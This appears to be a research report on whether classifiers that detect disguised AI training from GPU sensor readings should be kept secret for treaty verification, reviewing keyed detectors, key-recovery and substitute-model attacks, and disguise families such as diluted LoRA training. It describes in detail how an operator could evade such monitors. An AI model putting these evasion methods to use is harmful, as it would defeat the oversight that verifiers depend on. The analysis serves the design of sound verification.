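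Cryptographers expect a cipher to keep its key safe even from an attacker who can choose many messages and see them encrypted. Classifiers are not built to that standard. An alarm, or its absence, shows which side of the threshold a run fell on. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so in principle 18 perfectly chosen questions could single out one set from the 142,506. Real answers are less informative, and an operator can't question a treaty verifier freely, but every answer reveals part of an already small secret.

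Few ciphers have been proven unbreakable, so cryptographers publish a precise problem and gain confidence as experts fail to solve it. That confidence can be misplaced, as HAWK's designers found, but everyone knew what the claim was. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) tries to give classifiers a similar foundation. The defender randomly assigns the label +1 or −1 to each class of image and trains a classifier on those labels. The stated assumption is that attackers will find it hard to change an image in a way that flips the answer for most of the possible labellings.

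The attacker in this scheme gets no answers from the classifier, and can only train other models on public data and hope that what fools them will also fool the classifier. Under a treaty, an operator would be in the same position only if it never learned whether a run had set off an alarm, and a verifier that makes accusations could not hide that for long.

### Keyed intrusion detection

*Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection* (Mrdovic and Perunicic, 2008) describes an attempt to give a detector a true key and make the rest of its design public. The detector checks traffic arriving at a web server for attacks. Attackers had learned to make their attacks look harmless by padding them with content typical of normal traffic. Mrdovic and Perunicic wanted a detector that an attacker could study in full and still not imitate.

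The detector splits each packet into "words" at a set of separating characters, such as spaces and slashes. During training, it stores every word that appears in normal traffic, about 33,000 with the standard separators. It then scores each packet by the percentage of its words that are new. Most normal packets scored below 10, while no packet from the 15 test attacks scored below 55.

The key is the set of separators. Mrdovic and Perunicic replaced the standard ones with 20 characters drawn at random from the codes 9 to 127 and retrained the detector. The packets broke into strange fragments, but an attack still contained many that normal traffic did not, and again no attack packet scored below 55. An attacker who didn't know where the packets would be split couldn't tell which padding would count as normal.

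In theory, this is a good key. It is random, it has little effect on accuracy, and a site can replace it by retraining on recorded traffic. There are about 2.5 × 10²² ways to choose 20 characters from 119, equivalent to a 74-bit key. The idea became known as KIDS, for Keyed Intrusion Detection System, after a 2010 conference paper.

Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, then showed that recovering the key was "extremely simple" for an attacker who could send test packets and get feedback on them. Their attacks, in two settings, both needed only a small number of queries. The 74 bits protect against an attacker who has to guess the whole set at once. The key is much weaker if an attacker can test its parts separately, since 119 yes-or-no questions, one for each character, would be enough.

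A similar detector, Anagram, had the same weakness. It used a secret mask to decide how to process each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) found that an attacker who could feed it chosen inputs for a short time could recover the mask, and that evasion was then easier than if the detector had used no mask. A verifier that kept secret which 5 of 30 features it measured would run the same risk. An evader who learned which 5 they were would only need to disguise those, whereas a fully public classifier could have used all 30.

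### What a watermark detector's answers leak

Digital watermarking offers a closer parallel, because its detectors also look for a hidden signal that an opponent is trying to suppress. An image's owner uses a secret key to add a faint pattern to it, and a detector with the key checks whether a given image carries that pattern. Someone who wants to copy the image illegally tries to remove the pattern without spoiling the picture. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) showed that removing a watermark is mathematically the same problem as evading a classifier, because in both cases the attacker looks for the smallest change that moves a sample across a decision boundary.

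An attacker can find the detector's boundary from its answers. The attacker takes one image that the detector accepts and one that it rejects, and tests the image halfway between them. The answer shows which half of the path contains the boundary, and the attacker repeats the step on that half. Twenty answers locate the crossing to within one part in a million of the original distance. If the detector compares a weighted sum of its features with a threshold, as many such points as there are features normally determine the whole boundary. A detector with 25 features would therefore take about 500 answers, regardless of the key's length. A random forest has a more jagged boundary and would take more.

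Quiring and colleagues also showed that an attacker can remove a watermark without recovering the key or working out the detector's geometry. They attacked Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme that hides its pattern in a secret 256-dimensional space. They trained a small neural network to tell marked images from unmarked ones, using 40,000 images, half of them marked with the same key. They then altered 250 marked test images until the network classified them as unmarked, checking the results against the real detector. The detector failed to find the mark in any of them, and the images still looked good. Random noise of similar strength did much worse.

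An operator could not collect anywhere near forty thousand labelled examples by waiting for a treaty verifier to accuse it. How much it could learn from fewer and vaguer answers is a separate question, but stopping that learning requires limiting the answers, because a key does not prevent it.

Watermark designers have tried to limit what a detector's answers reveal about its boundary. One remedy is to randomize answers near the boundary. Attackers responded by repeating each query and mapping the points where the detector reports a watermark a fixed share of the time, which are as useful to them as the true boundary. Another remedy is to make the boundary more intricate, so that mapping it takes more queries. A third is to watch for suspicious series of queries, such as many samples close to the boundary, and then mislead or block whoever is sending them. A verifier could likewise watch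 for an operator whose permitted jobs repeatedly fall just under the threshold.

Keys suit watermarking better than workload detection because the owner of an image plants the signal and can make it as random as the key. The verifier has to rely on whatever traces training leaves, which are the same for everyone. However, an attacker who knows the watermark can defeat it, while an evader who knows the classifier still has to change how the chips behave, which takes extra computing time.

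### A key in front of the classifier

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, added a secret key to an otherwise public classifier to defend against small changes to an image that cause a neural network to misclassify it. The key determines a random rearrangement of the image's pixels. The defender applies the same rearrangement to every training image, trains an ordinary network on the shuffled images, and shuffles each new image the same way before classifying it.

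The pixels of a 784-pixel image can be shuffled in 784! ways, so a secret shuffle is equivalent to a key of about 6,400 bits. Taran and colleagues require the key to be random, independent of the training data and different for every classifier, so that each self-driving car, for example, would have its own. On handwritten digits, attacks raised the error rate of an unprotected network from 1% to between 92% and 100%. With the secret shuffle, the error rate under attack was between 9% and 18%, and the error rate on unaltered digits was up to 3%. On pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify, the shuffle again prevented most of the errors caused by attacks, but the error rate on unaltered pictures rose from about 8% to more than 11%.

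These results assume that the attacker knows the design and the training data and can observe the final answer, but does not know the key or any value inside the system. Taran and colleagues admit that an attacker who saw the shuffled image could easily discover the key, or could train a substitute for the shuffling step and attack as before. They think the assumption is reasonable because the classifier would run on protected servers or special chips. They also tested only attacks that use the network's gradients, which measure how the score changes as each pixel changes, and left other kinds for later work.

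In a treaty, the protected device would sit in the operator's building, and the operator has the most reason to open it. The verifier could avoid this by sending the sensor readings home and applying the key there, if the operator agreed to let the readings leave. Using a different key at each site would at least limit the damage, because opening one device would not expose the keys in the others.

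There is also a limit that no key can move, however well the verifier guards it. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probability that a disguised training run produces readings of some kind and the probability that permitted work does, taken over every possible kind of reading. Then for any detector, keyed or not,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *D*.

If *D* is 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the detection rate can't exceed 25%. Shuffling the readings or picking a random subset of them gives the verifier no new evidence. A key can therefore help against an evader who exploits the quirks of one classifier and leaves traces of training elsewhere in the signal, but not against one who makes training physically resemble inference.

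### Keyed classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The better recent papers on this idea test it against an attacker who knows the design. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for tampered images that has one secret bit for each pixel value. The detector turns the value into a whole number and rounds it to a neighbouring prime, down if the bit is 0 and up if it is 1, so 38 becomes either 37 or 41. Tampering changes the rounded image differently from how it changes a neural network's representation of the unrounded image, and the detector checks for this mismatch.

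Against most standard attacks, the detector was right 97% to 98% of the time. When Kaul and colleagues gave the attacker everything except the secret bits, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. The key for small colour images has 3,072 bits, but the attacker did not need to work out any of them. The attacker only had to look for changes that reduced the mismatch on average over all the keys the defender might have drawn. The detector remained useful, but a cipher weakened this much by an attacker without the key would be considered broken.

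*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a key to reorder and rescale the channels inside a neural network, so that someone tampering with its parameters can't easily find the sensitive ones. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, or almost 300 bits. The paper nevertheless presents the key only as a way to make attacks harder. It claims no cryptographic secrecy and acknowledges that statistics stored with the network may let an attacker sort the channels into rough groups.

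*Authority Backdoor* (2025) locks a network so that it works properly only when its input carries a secret pattern. An attacker reconstructed a pattern that restored the network's accuracy to over 90%. After the designers retrained the network with heavy noise, one model was only about 15% accurate with the same pattern. This is encouraging, but the pattern came from an attack on the network before it was retrained.

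Defences tested only against old attacks can fail abruptly. TraintoDefend trains a network to resist attackers who reconstruct its parameters from its outputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) changed how the standard attack groups the network's neurons, which raised recovery in the protected layer from 0% to 100% across six models. The largest relative error was about one part in five million. Such precision requires detailed outputs, which a verifier has no reason to hand over, but a verifier that tested its classifier's secrecy only against published attacks could likewise overestimate it.

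The most direct recent use of Kerckhoffs's principle is in work on power signals. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defence that uses a fixed, public rule to perturb the data from which an attacker's model makes its inferences. After the attacker retrained on perturbed examples, one model's accuracy recovered from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper classes any fixed public rule as obfuscation and suggests that a new secret pattern for each use would be more likely to withstand attack, because the attacker would have no fixed target to train against.

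None of the keyed detectors from 2008 to 2018 used a fresh secret each time. The separators in KIDS and the pixel order in Taran and colleagues' design stay the same while the classifier is in service, because changing either means retraining it. A verifier that wants a fresh secret for every use can more easily draw one outside the classifier, for instance by choosing at random which chips to measure and when.

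## How much does knowing the classifier help an operator hide training?

Knowing the classifier probably helps an evader a great deal, but nobody has measured how much. People usually quote a 43% detection rate against an evader who has read the classifier's code, but in that experiment the evader had studied an older version than the one that scored the disguised runs. Against the version the evader had studied, the detection rate fell as low as 6%. In a separate experiment with a different sensor, the hardest disguise lowered the detection rate to between 48% and 88%, even though its designers had not tailored it to the classifier.

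### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200, on machines with up to eight chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Nearly half of the training runs (421) were disguised.

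Rahman and Tajdari computed 166 features from each window of once-a-second readings of the nine on-chip counters. The features included the average and spread of every counter, how regularly the power draw repeated, and how memory use changed over time. A random forest of 400 trees then classified the window. With 30-second windows, it was 98.2% accurate, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

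These figures mostly describe disguises that were also in the classifier's training data. The test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, including nearly all of the disguised ones, and the forest could train on one run of a disguise before scoring another. Rahman and Tajdari sorted their disguises into 20 families, 18 of which did not rely on white-box access. When a family was absent from the training data, the average detection rate was lower, at 95.2% over those 18 and 92.2% over all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite 98.2% as the average for unfamiliar disguises.

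Rahman and Tajdari developed the 20 families over five rounds. In each round, they looked for weaknesses in the latest classifier, wrote new disguises to exploit them, and then hardened the classifier against those disguises. In some rounds, they also gave it new features. To see how the classifier would handle an unforeseen disguise, they removed one family from its training examples, retrained it on the rest, and tested it on the missing family.

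| Round | Class of disguise | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection by the hardened classifier, family unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations of these on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
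| 5 | White-box disguises | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In all five rounds, the hardened classifier caught 100% of the disguises it had trained on, so hardening works extremely well against disguises the verifier has already recorded. It works less consistently against new ones. The classifier detected 15 of the 20 disguise families at rates above 90% when it first encountered them, and the other five at rates from 43% to 87%. Three of those five did not involve white-box access.

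The average detection rate across families is a poor guide for a treaty, because an evader will choose a disguise that is hard to detect. A random pick from the 20 families would face an average detection rate of 92%, but an evader with a copy of the classifier could score all 20 beforehand and use the one with a rate of 43%. Choosing therefore lowers the detection rate by about 50 percentage points, even if the evader can't improve any of the disguises. But an evader may not need the classifier to choose, because both 2026 studies are public and found the same class of disguise hardest to detect.

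### What the evader knew in the white-box round

At the start of round five, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the internals of the round-four classifier. Some of the new disguises exploited details peculiar to that version, and its detection rate ranged from 6% to 100% depending on the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari also estimate, but did not measure, that a classifier with no hardening would catch only 0–20% of white-box evaders.

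In a single update to the defence, Rahman and Tajdari then retrained the classifier on white-box disguises, added features that describe how a job's memory use settles after it starts, and collected more recordings of ordinary inference on data-centre chips. The new classifier caught every white-box disguise it had been trained on.

The 43–87% range comes from testing this new classifier on a white-box family left out of its training. There were two such families, and both diluted training by mixing it with inference. The classifier caught the one that trained the full model 87% of the time and the one that used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) 43% of the time. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights added to the model.

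The evaders in this test had planned against the round-four classifier and never saw the one that scored them. Kimpson describes the drop as a fall in detection against disguises the classifier had not been fitted to. The forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* less accurately treats the 43% as the result for an evader who knows the classifier and can act on that knowledge.

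The right figure for a treaty negotiator to use depends on whether the detector changes after the operator has read it. If the parties publish a detector and leave it unchanged, the operator can study the version in service, so the relevant result is the round-four classifier's 6–100%. The low end matters most, since the operator would use its best disguise. If the verifier secretly retrains the detector after a disclosure or leak, the 43–87% is the better guide, as long as the operator keeps using disguises made for the old version.

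No figure exists for a detector that the verifier hardens against white-box disguises before publishing it. Rahman and Tajdari expect white-box attacks to become much less effective once a classifier has learned from a few of them, but they base this on evaders who had an out-of-date copy of the classifier. They call for more white-box rounds to find out whether resistance keeps improving or an evader with access can always win, and how much performance the evader would give up.

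The 43% is also an uncertain forecast for a secretly updated detector. It is an average over only three variants of one disguise, while the 6% appears to be the lowest rate for any single variant, so the gap between the two figures overstates what the update achieved. The forest's designers also already knew about the held-out disguises, even though the forest had not been trained on them. Rahman and Tajdari added the memory features because an evader had already fooled an earlier classifier about memory use. A verifier who had never seen such an evader might not have thought to add those features.

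### Knowledge or a better disguise?

The lowest detection rate by the previous round's classifier fell from 71% in round four to 6% in round five. It is tempting to put all 65 points down to white-box access, but the disguises changed too. Let *x* be the percentage of round-five disguises of the same class that the round-four classifier would have caught if the evader had designed them without seeing it. Then

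71 − 6 = (71 − *x*) + (*x* − 6).

71 − *x* is the effect of a better class of disguise, and *x* − 6 is the effect of knowing the classifier, which is also what the verifier would gain from keeping it secret. Knowing the classifier would account for 59 of the 65 points if *x* were 65, but only 9 if *x* were 15. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure *x*. The sum also leaves out the improvement in the classifier between the two rounds.

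One comparison suggests that the disguise matters a lot. In round three, evaders without white-box access had already diluted training with inference. When this family was new to the hardened classifier, its detection rate was 87.3%, compared with 87.4% for the white-box family that diluted full-model training. Studying an old version of the classifier seems not to have helped the white-box evaders once the defender had updated it. Detection fell to 43% only when they switched to low-rank adaptation, which changes few weights and so leaves fainter traces. However, the two dilution families had only four and eight variants, and the comparison can't show what an evader would gain from knowing the current version.

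However, comparing round five with the earlier rounds probably understates the value of secrecy. Rahman and Tajdari wrote both the classifier and the disguises, and they aimed each round's disguises at weaknesses they had found in the classifier. The evaders in rounds one to four were therefore already partly informed, even without formal white-box access. A state facing a truly secret classifier would probably have done worse than they did.

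Knowing which sensors are in use may matter as much to an evader as knowing the classifier. During 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket. For four families of disguise that made the computer's main processor work hard, the wall reading exceeded the power reported by the graphics chip by 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. The on-chip counters can't register this extra load, so a disguise tailored to them could be conspicuous to a wall meter the evader doesn't know about.

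All of this assumes that the verifier receives genuine readings. An operator who could forge the counters might replay an old recording of inference, which would get past a secret classifier as easily as a public one. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make tamper-resistant telemetry a condition of their results. The page *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* on Manifund, a research funding site, describes Rahman's next project, which moves to external instruments such as microphones, a thermal camera and magnetic sensors.

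### Disguises that did not adapt

Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe avoids the forgery problem because it would belong to the verifier. They used it to make 930 ordinary five-second recordings of an NVIDIA H200. The recordings covered 17 language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their two-stage forest classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

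Gargiulo and Kulp then chose four disguises and ran each one ten times on every model, producing 680 more recordings. One disguise altered the optimizer update, another slowed the training, a third diluted it with inference, and the fourth combined dilution with low-rank adaptation. They fixed all four in advance and did not adjust them in response to the detector's scores. They say the disguises are not a comprehensive test against an adversary.

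Before hardening, the detector caught every run with an altered update, 74–92% of slowed runs, 80–100% of diluted runs and 30–74% of runs using diluted low-rank adaptation. Gargiulo and Kulp then hardened it on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of runs for every disguise except diluted low-rank adaptation, for which it caught only 48–88%. When hardening included that disguise on other models, it caught 86–100%.

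Gargiulo and Kulp's 48–88% and Rahman and Tajdari's 43–87% measure different things, despite being almost identical. The first is a 95% interval for a single disguise, and its width reflects how much the 17 models differ. The ends of the second are the average rates for two separate disguises. The evaders' knowledge also differed, since Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises made no use of any version of the classifier. A similar class of disguise did this well without such knowledge, which is further evidence that the disguise itself accounts for much of the drop. The sensors, window lengths and details of the disguises differ too much between the studies to estimate its share.

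### The added rule

Gargiulo and Kulp found that their forest was missing diluted low-rank adaptation because the optimizer update took up only about 1% of each five-second recording. The forest's features summarise the whole recording, so the update barely changed them. They added a rule to detect the update directly, as a short dip in the current.

The rule first measures the strength of the current, *e*, every half millisecond and smooths it over 20 milliseconds to get *ē*. The depth of the deepest dip is

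depth = 1 − min(*ē*) / median(*e*).

The depth of a dip ranges from 0 for a perfectly steady current to 1 for a complete drop to zero. If the forest labels a recording as inference, the rule changes the label to training when the dip is deeper than a threshold and most of the signal within it is at low frequencies. The frequency condition is meant to exclude dips that occur when the chip is idle.

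With this rule, detection of diluted low-rank adaptation rose to 90–100% for the unhardened detector and 98–100% for the hardened one. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold just high enough that the rule relabelled none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, but it added some false alarms on recordings held out from this calibration.

In this test, Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after studying the disguise, and the disguise could not change in response. The median dip in the disguised recordings had a depth of about 0.68, well above the hardened detector's threshold of 0.32. That margin is comfortable if the evader doesn't know the rule, but an evader who had read the paper would know which measurement to change. Nobody has tested whether such an evader could get below the threshold and still train a useful model. The 98% therefore applies to a rule that the operator doesn't know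 about or can't adapt to.

### What the disguises cost

Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much their disguises slowed training, but Gargiulo and Kulp did on four of their models. They compared how many words or word fragments of training text the chip processed each second with the rate for ordinary training of the full model. Throughput fell by 28.1% to 69.3%. At the top of that range, a run would take about 3.3 times as long or need about 3.3 times as many chips. Diluted low-rank adaptation reduced throughput by between 34% and 69%, and was the slowest disguise on three of the four models. It also limits what the evader can teach the model, because most of the weights stay fixed, and the throughput figures don't account for that limit.

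These overheads apply to an evader without access to the classifier. An evader who could compute the score might need less overhead, because they could disguise the run only as much as the threshold requires. Knowing about the added rule might instead lead an evader to take on more overhead to get around it. A study that reported only detection rates would not show either effect.

### The cost of hardening

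Hardening can also cause more false alarms for honest operators. Kimpson ran both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published forests on his own recordings, including three runs where training shared a chip with inference. The unhardened forest missed one of the three completely. The hardened forest caught all three, but it also flagged every window of prefill (the phase of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt), compared with 2.4% for the unhardened forest.

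Prefill is part of serving almost any language model, so an inspectorate using the hardened forest on these chips would constantly get alarms about permitted work. This may be partly because Kimpson sampled the current about 50 times more slowly than Gargiulo and Kulp and ran a much smaller model. Kimpson concludes that the verifier could not have predicted the result by examining either forest.

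The unhardened forest missed a run that Kimpson had not designed around it, so keeping the classifier secret would not have stopped that run. Secrecy would only have left an evader unsure beforehand whether the run would pass.

### Detection by what the evader knew

The table lists the main results by what the evader knows. The rates in different rows come from different disguises, and the two studies used different sensors, so the gap between two rows does not measure how much that knowledge helps.

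| What the evader knew | Classifier that scored the runs | Study | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No white-box access, but the designers had built the classifier | Hardened on other disguises | Rahman and Tajdari, rounds 1–4 | 59–100% |
| The version in use | Round-four classifier, unchanged | Rahman and Tajdari, round 5 | 6–100% |
| The previous version | Updated, with the evader's disguise unseen | Rahman and Tajdari, round 5 | 43–87% |
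| The previous version | Updated, with the evader's disguise seen | Rahman and Tajdari, round 5 | 100% |
| Nothing used; disguise fixed in advance | Hardened on other disguises | Gargiulo and Kulp, hardest disguise | 48–88% |
| Nothing used; disguise fixed in advance | The same, with the added rule | Gargiulo and Kulp, hardest disguise | 98–100% |
| The updated classifier, or the added rule | The same one | None | Not tested |

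Kimpson's November 2026 study does not fill the last row, because his disguises did not adapt to the detector either and did not include diluted low-rank adaptation. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of the several-chip disguises even when they were new to it, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. But Rahman and Tajdari designed all four families of these disguises before the white-box round, so the result also doesn't cover an evader who has the classifier.

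### An experiment to isolate the value of secrecy

Malware researchers have run a comparison much like the one missing here. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that Gmail uses to identify file types before scanning attachments. They compared attacks that changed ten bytes of a file, using the same 1,130 files throughout. Attackers succeeded 90% of the time when they had the classifier's exact parameters, and 35% of the time when they had only a sibling model, built the same way from a different random start. Keeping the parameters secret therefore lowered the success rate by 55 percentage points, although the gap narrowed as the attackers trained more siblings.

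For workload classifiers, the experiment would use a single fixed classifier with a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. The organisers would recruit several teams who had no part in building it and randomly assign them to two groups. Teams in the open group would receive the features, parameters and threshold. Teams in the closed group would know the type of sensor and could read all the published literature, because real attackers seldom start from nothing. According to Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attackers rarely have full knowledge of a deployed classifier but can learn a significant amount about it from various sources.

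The two groups should differ only in what they know about the classifier. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, calls this attacker parity and gives every attack it compares the same set of permitted changes. Here, both groups would have the same chips, the same number of hours and the same freedom to alter their software, and each team would have to train the same model to the same standard. Each team would then submit a fixed number of finished runs, and the organisers would score each run once without telling the teams the result.

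If *d* is the detection rate in each group, the value of secrecy is

*V* = *d*_closed − *d*_open.

The organisers should also compare how much computing each group needed to meet the required standard. Adding a third group with access to the previous version of the classifier would show how much a secret update helps detection. Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round came closest to testing this, but their defender changed the features and the examples at the same time.

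Running the test on both a hardened and an unhardened classifier would show whether hardening can replace secrecy. *REPLICANT* recommends white-box attacks to measure what hardening adds. In the closed group, a failed disguise might mean that the classifier is robust, or only that the team couldn't find a good disguise without seeing the classifier. The open group removes that ambiguity. If hardening brought the open group's detection rate up to the closed group's, the verifier would lose little by letting the operator read the code.

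With 100 independent runs in each group and detection rates near 50%, the margin of error on *V* would be about 14 percentage points, small enough to tell a large effect from none. Runs by the same team will resemble each other, so the number of teams matters more than the number of runs. The computing for a first test on single chips need not be expensive. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings took about 117 chip-hours in total. Most of the cost would probably be the teams' time.

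## How can an operator learn a secret classifier, and how long does secrecy last?

An operator can build a rough copy of a secret classifier before the verifier switches it on, and can improve the copy by watching which jobs the verifier questions. The exact classifier is harder to get, but staff can leak it, the operator's engineers can study the installed equipment, and the verifier may have to reveal part of it to prove a violation. No treaty relies on a secret classifier yet, so nobody knows how long one would stay secret. With plausible numbers, secrecy that initially raises the detection rate by 40 percentage points raises it by an average of about 17 points over ten years.

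### Substitute models

An evader can imitate a classifier it can't see by building a substitute model. It runs training and inference on its own chips, records them, and trains the substitute on the recordings. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that inputs that fool a substitute can also fool the target, even when the two are different kinds of models, including decision trees. After 800 queries, attackers using substitutes made a commercial classifier from Amazon misclassify 96% of altered inputs and one from Google misclassify 89%.

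An evader with a data centre already has most of what it needs to train its own classifier, because the 2026 studies published their recordings or code. A classifier trained on the evader's chips might differ from one trained on the verifier's, but transfer tests by Rahman and Tajdari suggest that this is a small problem. A classifier trained on one model of data-centre chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, and one trained on eight chip models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. Classifiers trained on consumer chips did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre hardware. The tests measured accuracy, not whether two classifiers would agree on disguised runs.

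The evader does not need to copy the verifier's instrument closely either. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector performed almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. Unfamiliar disguises reduced their hardened detector's performance more than unfamiliar AI models did, so an evader could build a substitute classifier with whatever models it has, but would have to guess which disguises the verifier used for hardening. The recordings of those disguises are probably the hardest part of the classifier to reconstruct from outside. *GENADA* (2026), a paper on attacking time-series classifiers, advises training a substitute on the target's own training data, which an evader can't fully do without the hardening recordings.

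The closest precedent is malware detectors that read the performance counters built into processors. According to *Silent Blindness* (2026), researchers reverse-engineered a deployed detector of this kind and easily evaded it. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) also reports that once someone has reverse-engineered these detectors, malware can easily evade them without slowing down much. Training should be harder to hide, because a large training run needs far more computation than malware needs to do damage.

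### How closely a substitute has to match

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested how much the choice of substitute matters, using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. In each attack, the attacker alters an image slightly until it fools the substitute, then submits it to the target without any trial queries. Some of the classifiers were "defended", meaning their designers had strengthened them against altered images, often by training similar to hardening.

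Attackers did better when the substitute matched the target. The table shows the average error rate across the nine attacks on a standard set of small images, using a defended substitute of medium strength.

| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |

The attack that worked best on defended targets raised their error rate by only 3.4 percentage points when it used an undefended substitute, but by 17.2 points when it used a defended one. Even with the defended substitute, the targets classified about 70% of the altered images correctly.

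Since matching helps, a defender might gain by hiding whether its model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues calculated the gain by treating the choice as a game. For one attack on a larger set of images, the target's error rates were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended substitute** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended substitute** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces a defended model faces a defended substitute and an error rate of 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can use an undefended model with some probability *q*, set so that the attacker does equally well with either substitute:

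58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*).

This gives *q* ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both sets of images. Openness raised the defender's error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points.

Hiding whether a model is defended helps little, because a defended model is usually the better choice and an attacker can guess that it was chosen. Treaty verifiers have the same problem, since a sensible verifier will harden its classifier and the evader will assume that it has. Hiding the exact parameters can help far more, as the 55-point difference in the experiment on Gmail's file classifier showed.

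Substitutes also work on signals that change over time, such as power traces. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), recordings altered to fool one neural network reduced a second network's accuracy by 38% or 43%, depending on the attack. The two networks had different designs but the same training data.

The percentages from image studies are still weak evidence about workload classifiers. An attacker can set every pixel of an image directly, but an evader can change a trace only indirectly, by changing what the chips do. The image attacks also had to be too faint for a person to notice. An evader doesn't have to meet that limit, but the disguised run must still train a useful model at an affordable cost. Most of these attacks were also designed for neural networks, while the workload classifiers of 2026 are mostly random forests. The general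 finding that closer substitutes work better probably applies to workload classifiers too. Testing it would require two workload classifiers built by separate teams and a count of how many disguises made for one also fool the other.

### Learning from the verifier's challenges

A substitute is more useful if the evader can check it against the real detector. Under a treaty, the evader would get answers by seeing which jobs the verifier questions and which it lets pass. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, worked out how many such answers an attacker needs.

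They treat each job as a point whose coordinates are its features. The attacker starts from the job it would most like to run, *x*ᴬ, which the detector flags, and looks for the cheapest change that avoids the flag. The cost of changing the job to *x* is

*A*(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᴬ|,

where *c*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. The attacker doesn't have to map the detector's whole boundary. It only has to narrow the range in which the cheapest escape can lie, and this takes far fewer queries.

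Suppose the flagged region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two flagged points never leaves it. With *D* features, the search then takes at most

*L* + 2*D*(2⌈√*L*⌉ + 1)

queries, where *L* is the number of halvings needed to narrow the range and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a detector with 25 features, take an attacker who at first knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 16 and wants to get within 10% of it. Then *L* is 5 and the limit is 355 queries.

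The answer changes completely if cost is the straight-line distance between the two points instead of a sum of separate changes. In the worst case, an attacker who wants to get within a fraction *ε* of the lowest cost then needs at least

[(1 + *ε*)² / ((1 + *ε*)² − 1)]^((*D* − 2)/2)

queries. For 25 features and the same 10% target, that is about 560 million. But an evader may settle for a disguise that costs up to twice the minimum, and the formula then guarantees the verifier only 28 queries. The real number could be much higher, but a verifier can't count on it.

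Signature checks can be easier to search when they accept everything within a certain distance of typical permitted work, because the region they accept is then convex. Nelson and colleagues found an efficient way to search these checks under both measures of cost. A random forest generally has no convex region of either kind, and their results don't cover it.

These counts all assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any point it likes and gets the classifier's true answer each time. Nelson and colleagues warn that real attackers may get noisy or partial answers and may know only some of the features. They must also submit real objects. To test a set of feature values on a treaty detector, an evader has to find a program that makes the chips produce those values.

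Query counts also treat every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that an attacker's real cost is

*Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged,

where *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the much larger extra cost of one that the detector flags. Someone testing a social network's image filter may lose an account whenever a test fails. In their experiments on existing attacks, at least half the queries drew a flag. The attack with the fewest queries used 328, of which the detector flagged 244. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned it to draw fewer flags, but a version that drew 2.5 times fewer would still draw about 100.

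A state that tests disguised training runs under a verifier's sensors risks exposure each time, since even one flag could reveal a violation. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each run, the chance that five runs all escape is about 3%. The state therefore can't use this method to learn how the classifier responds to hundreds of runs.

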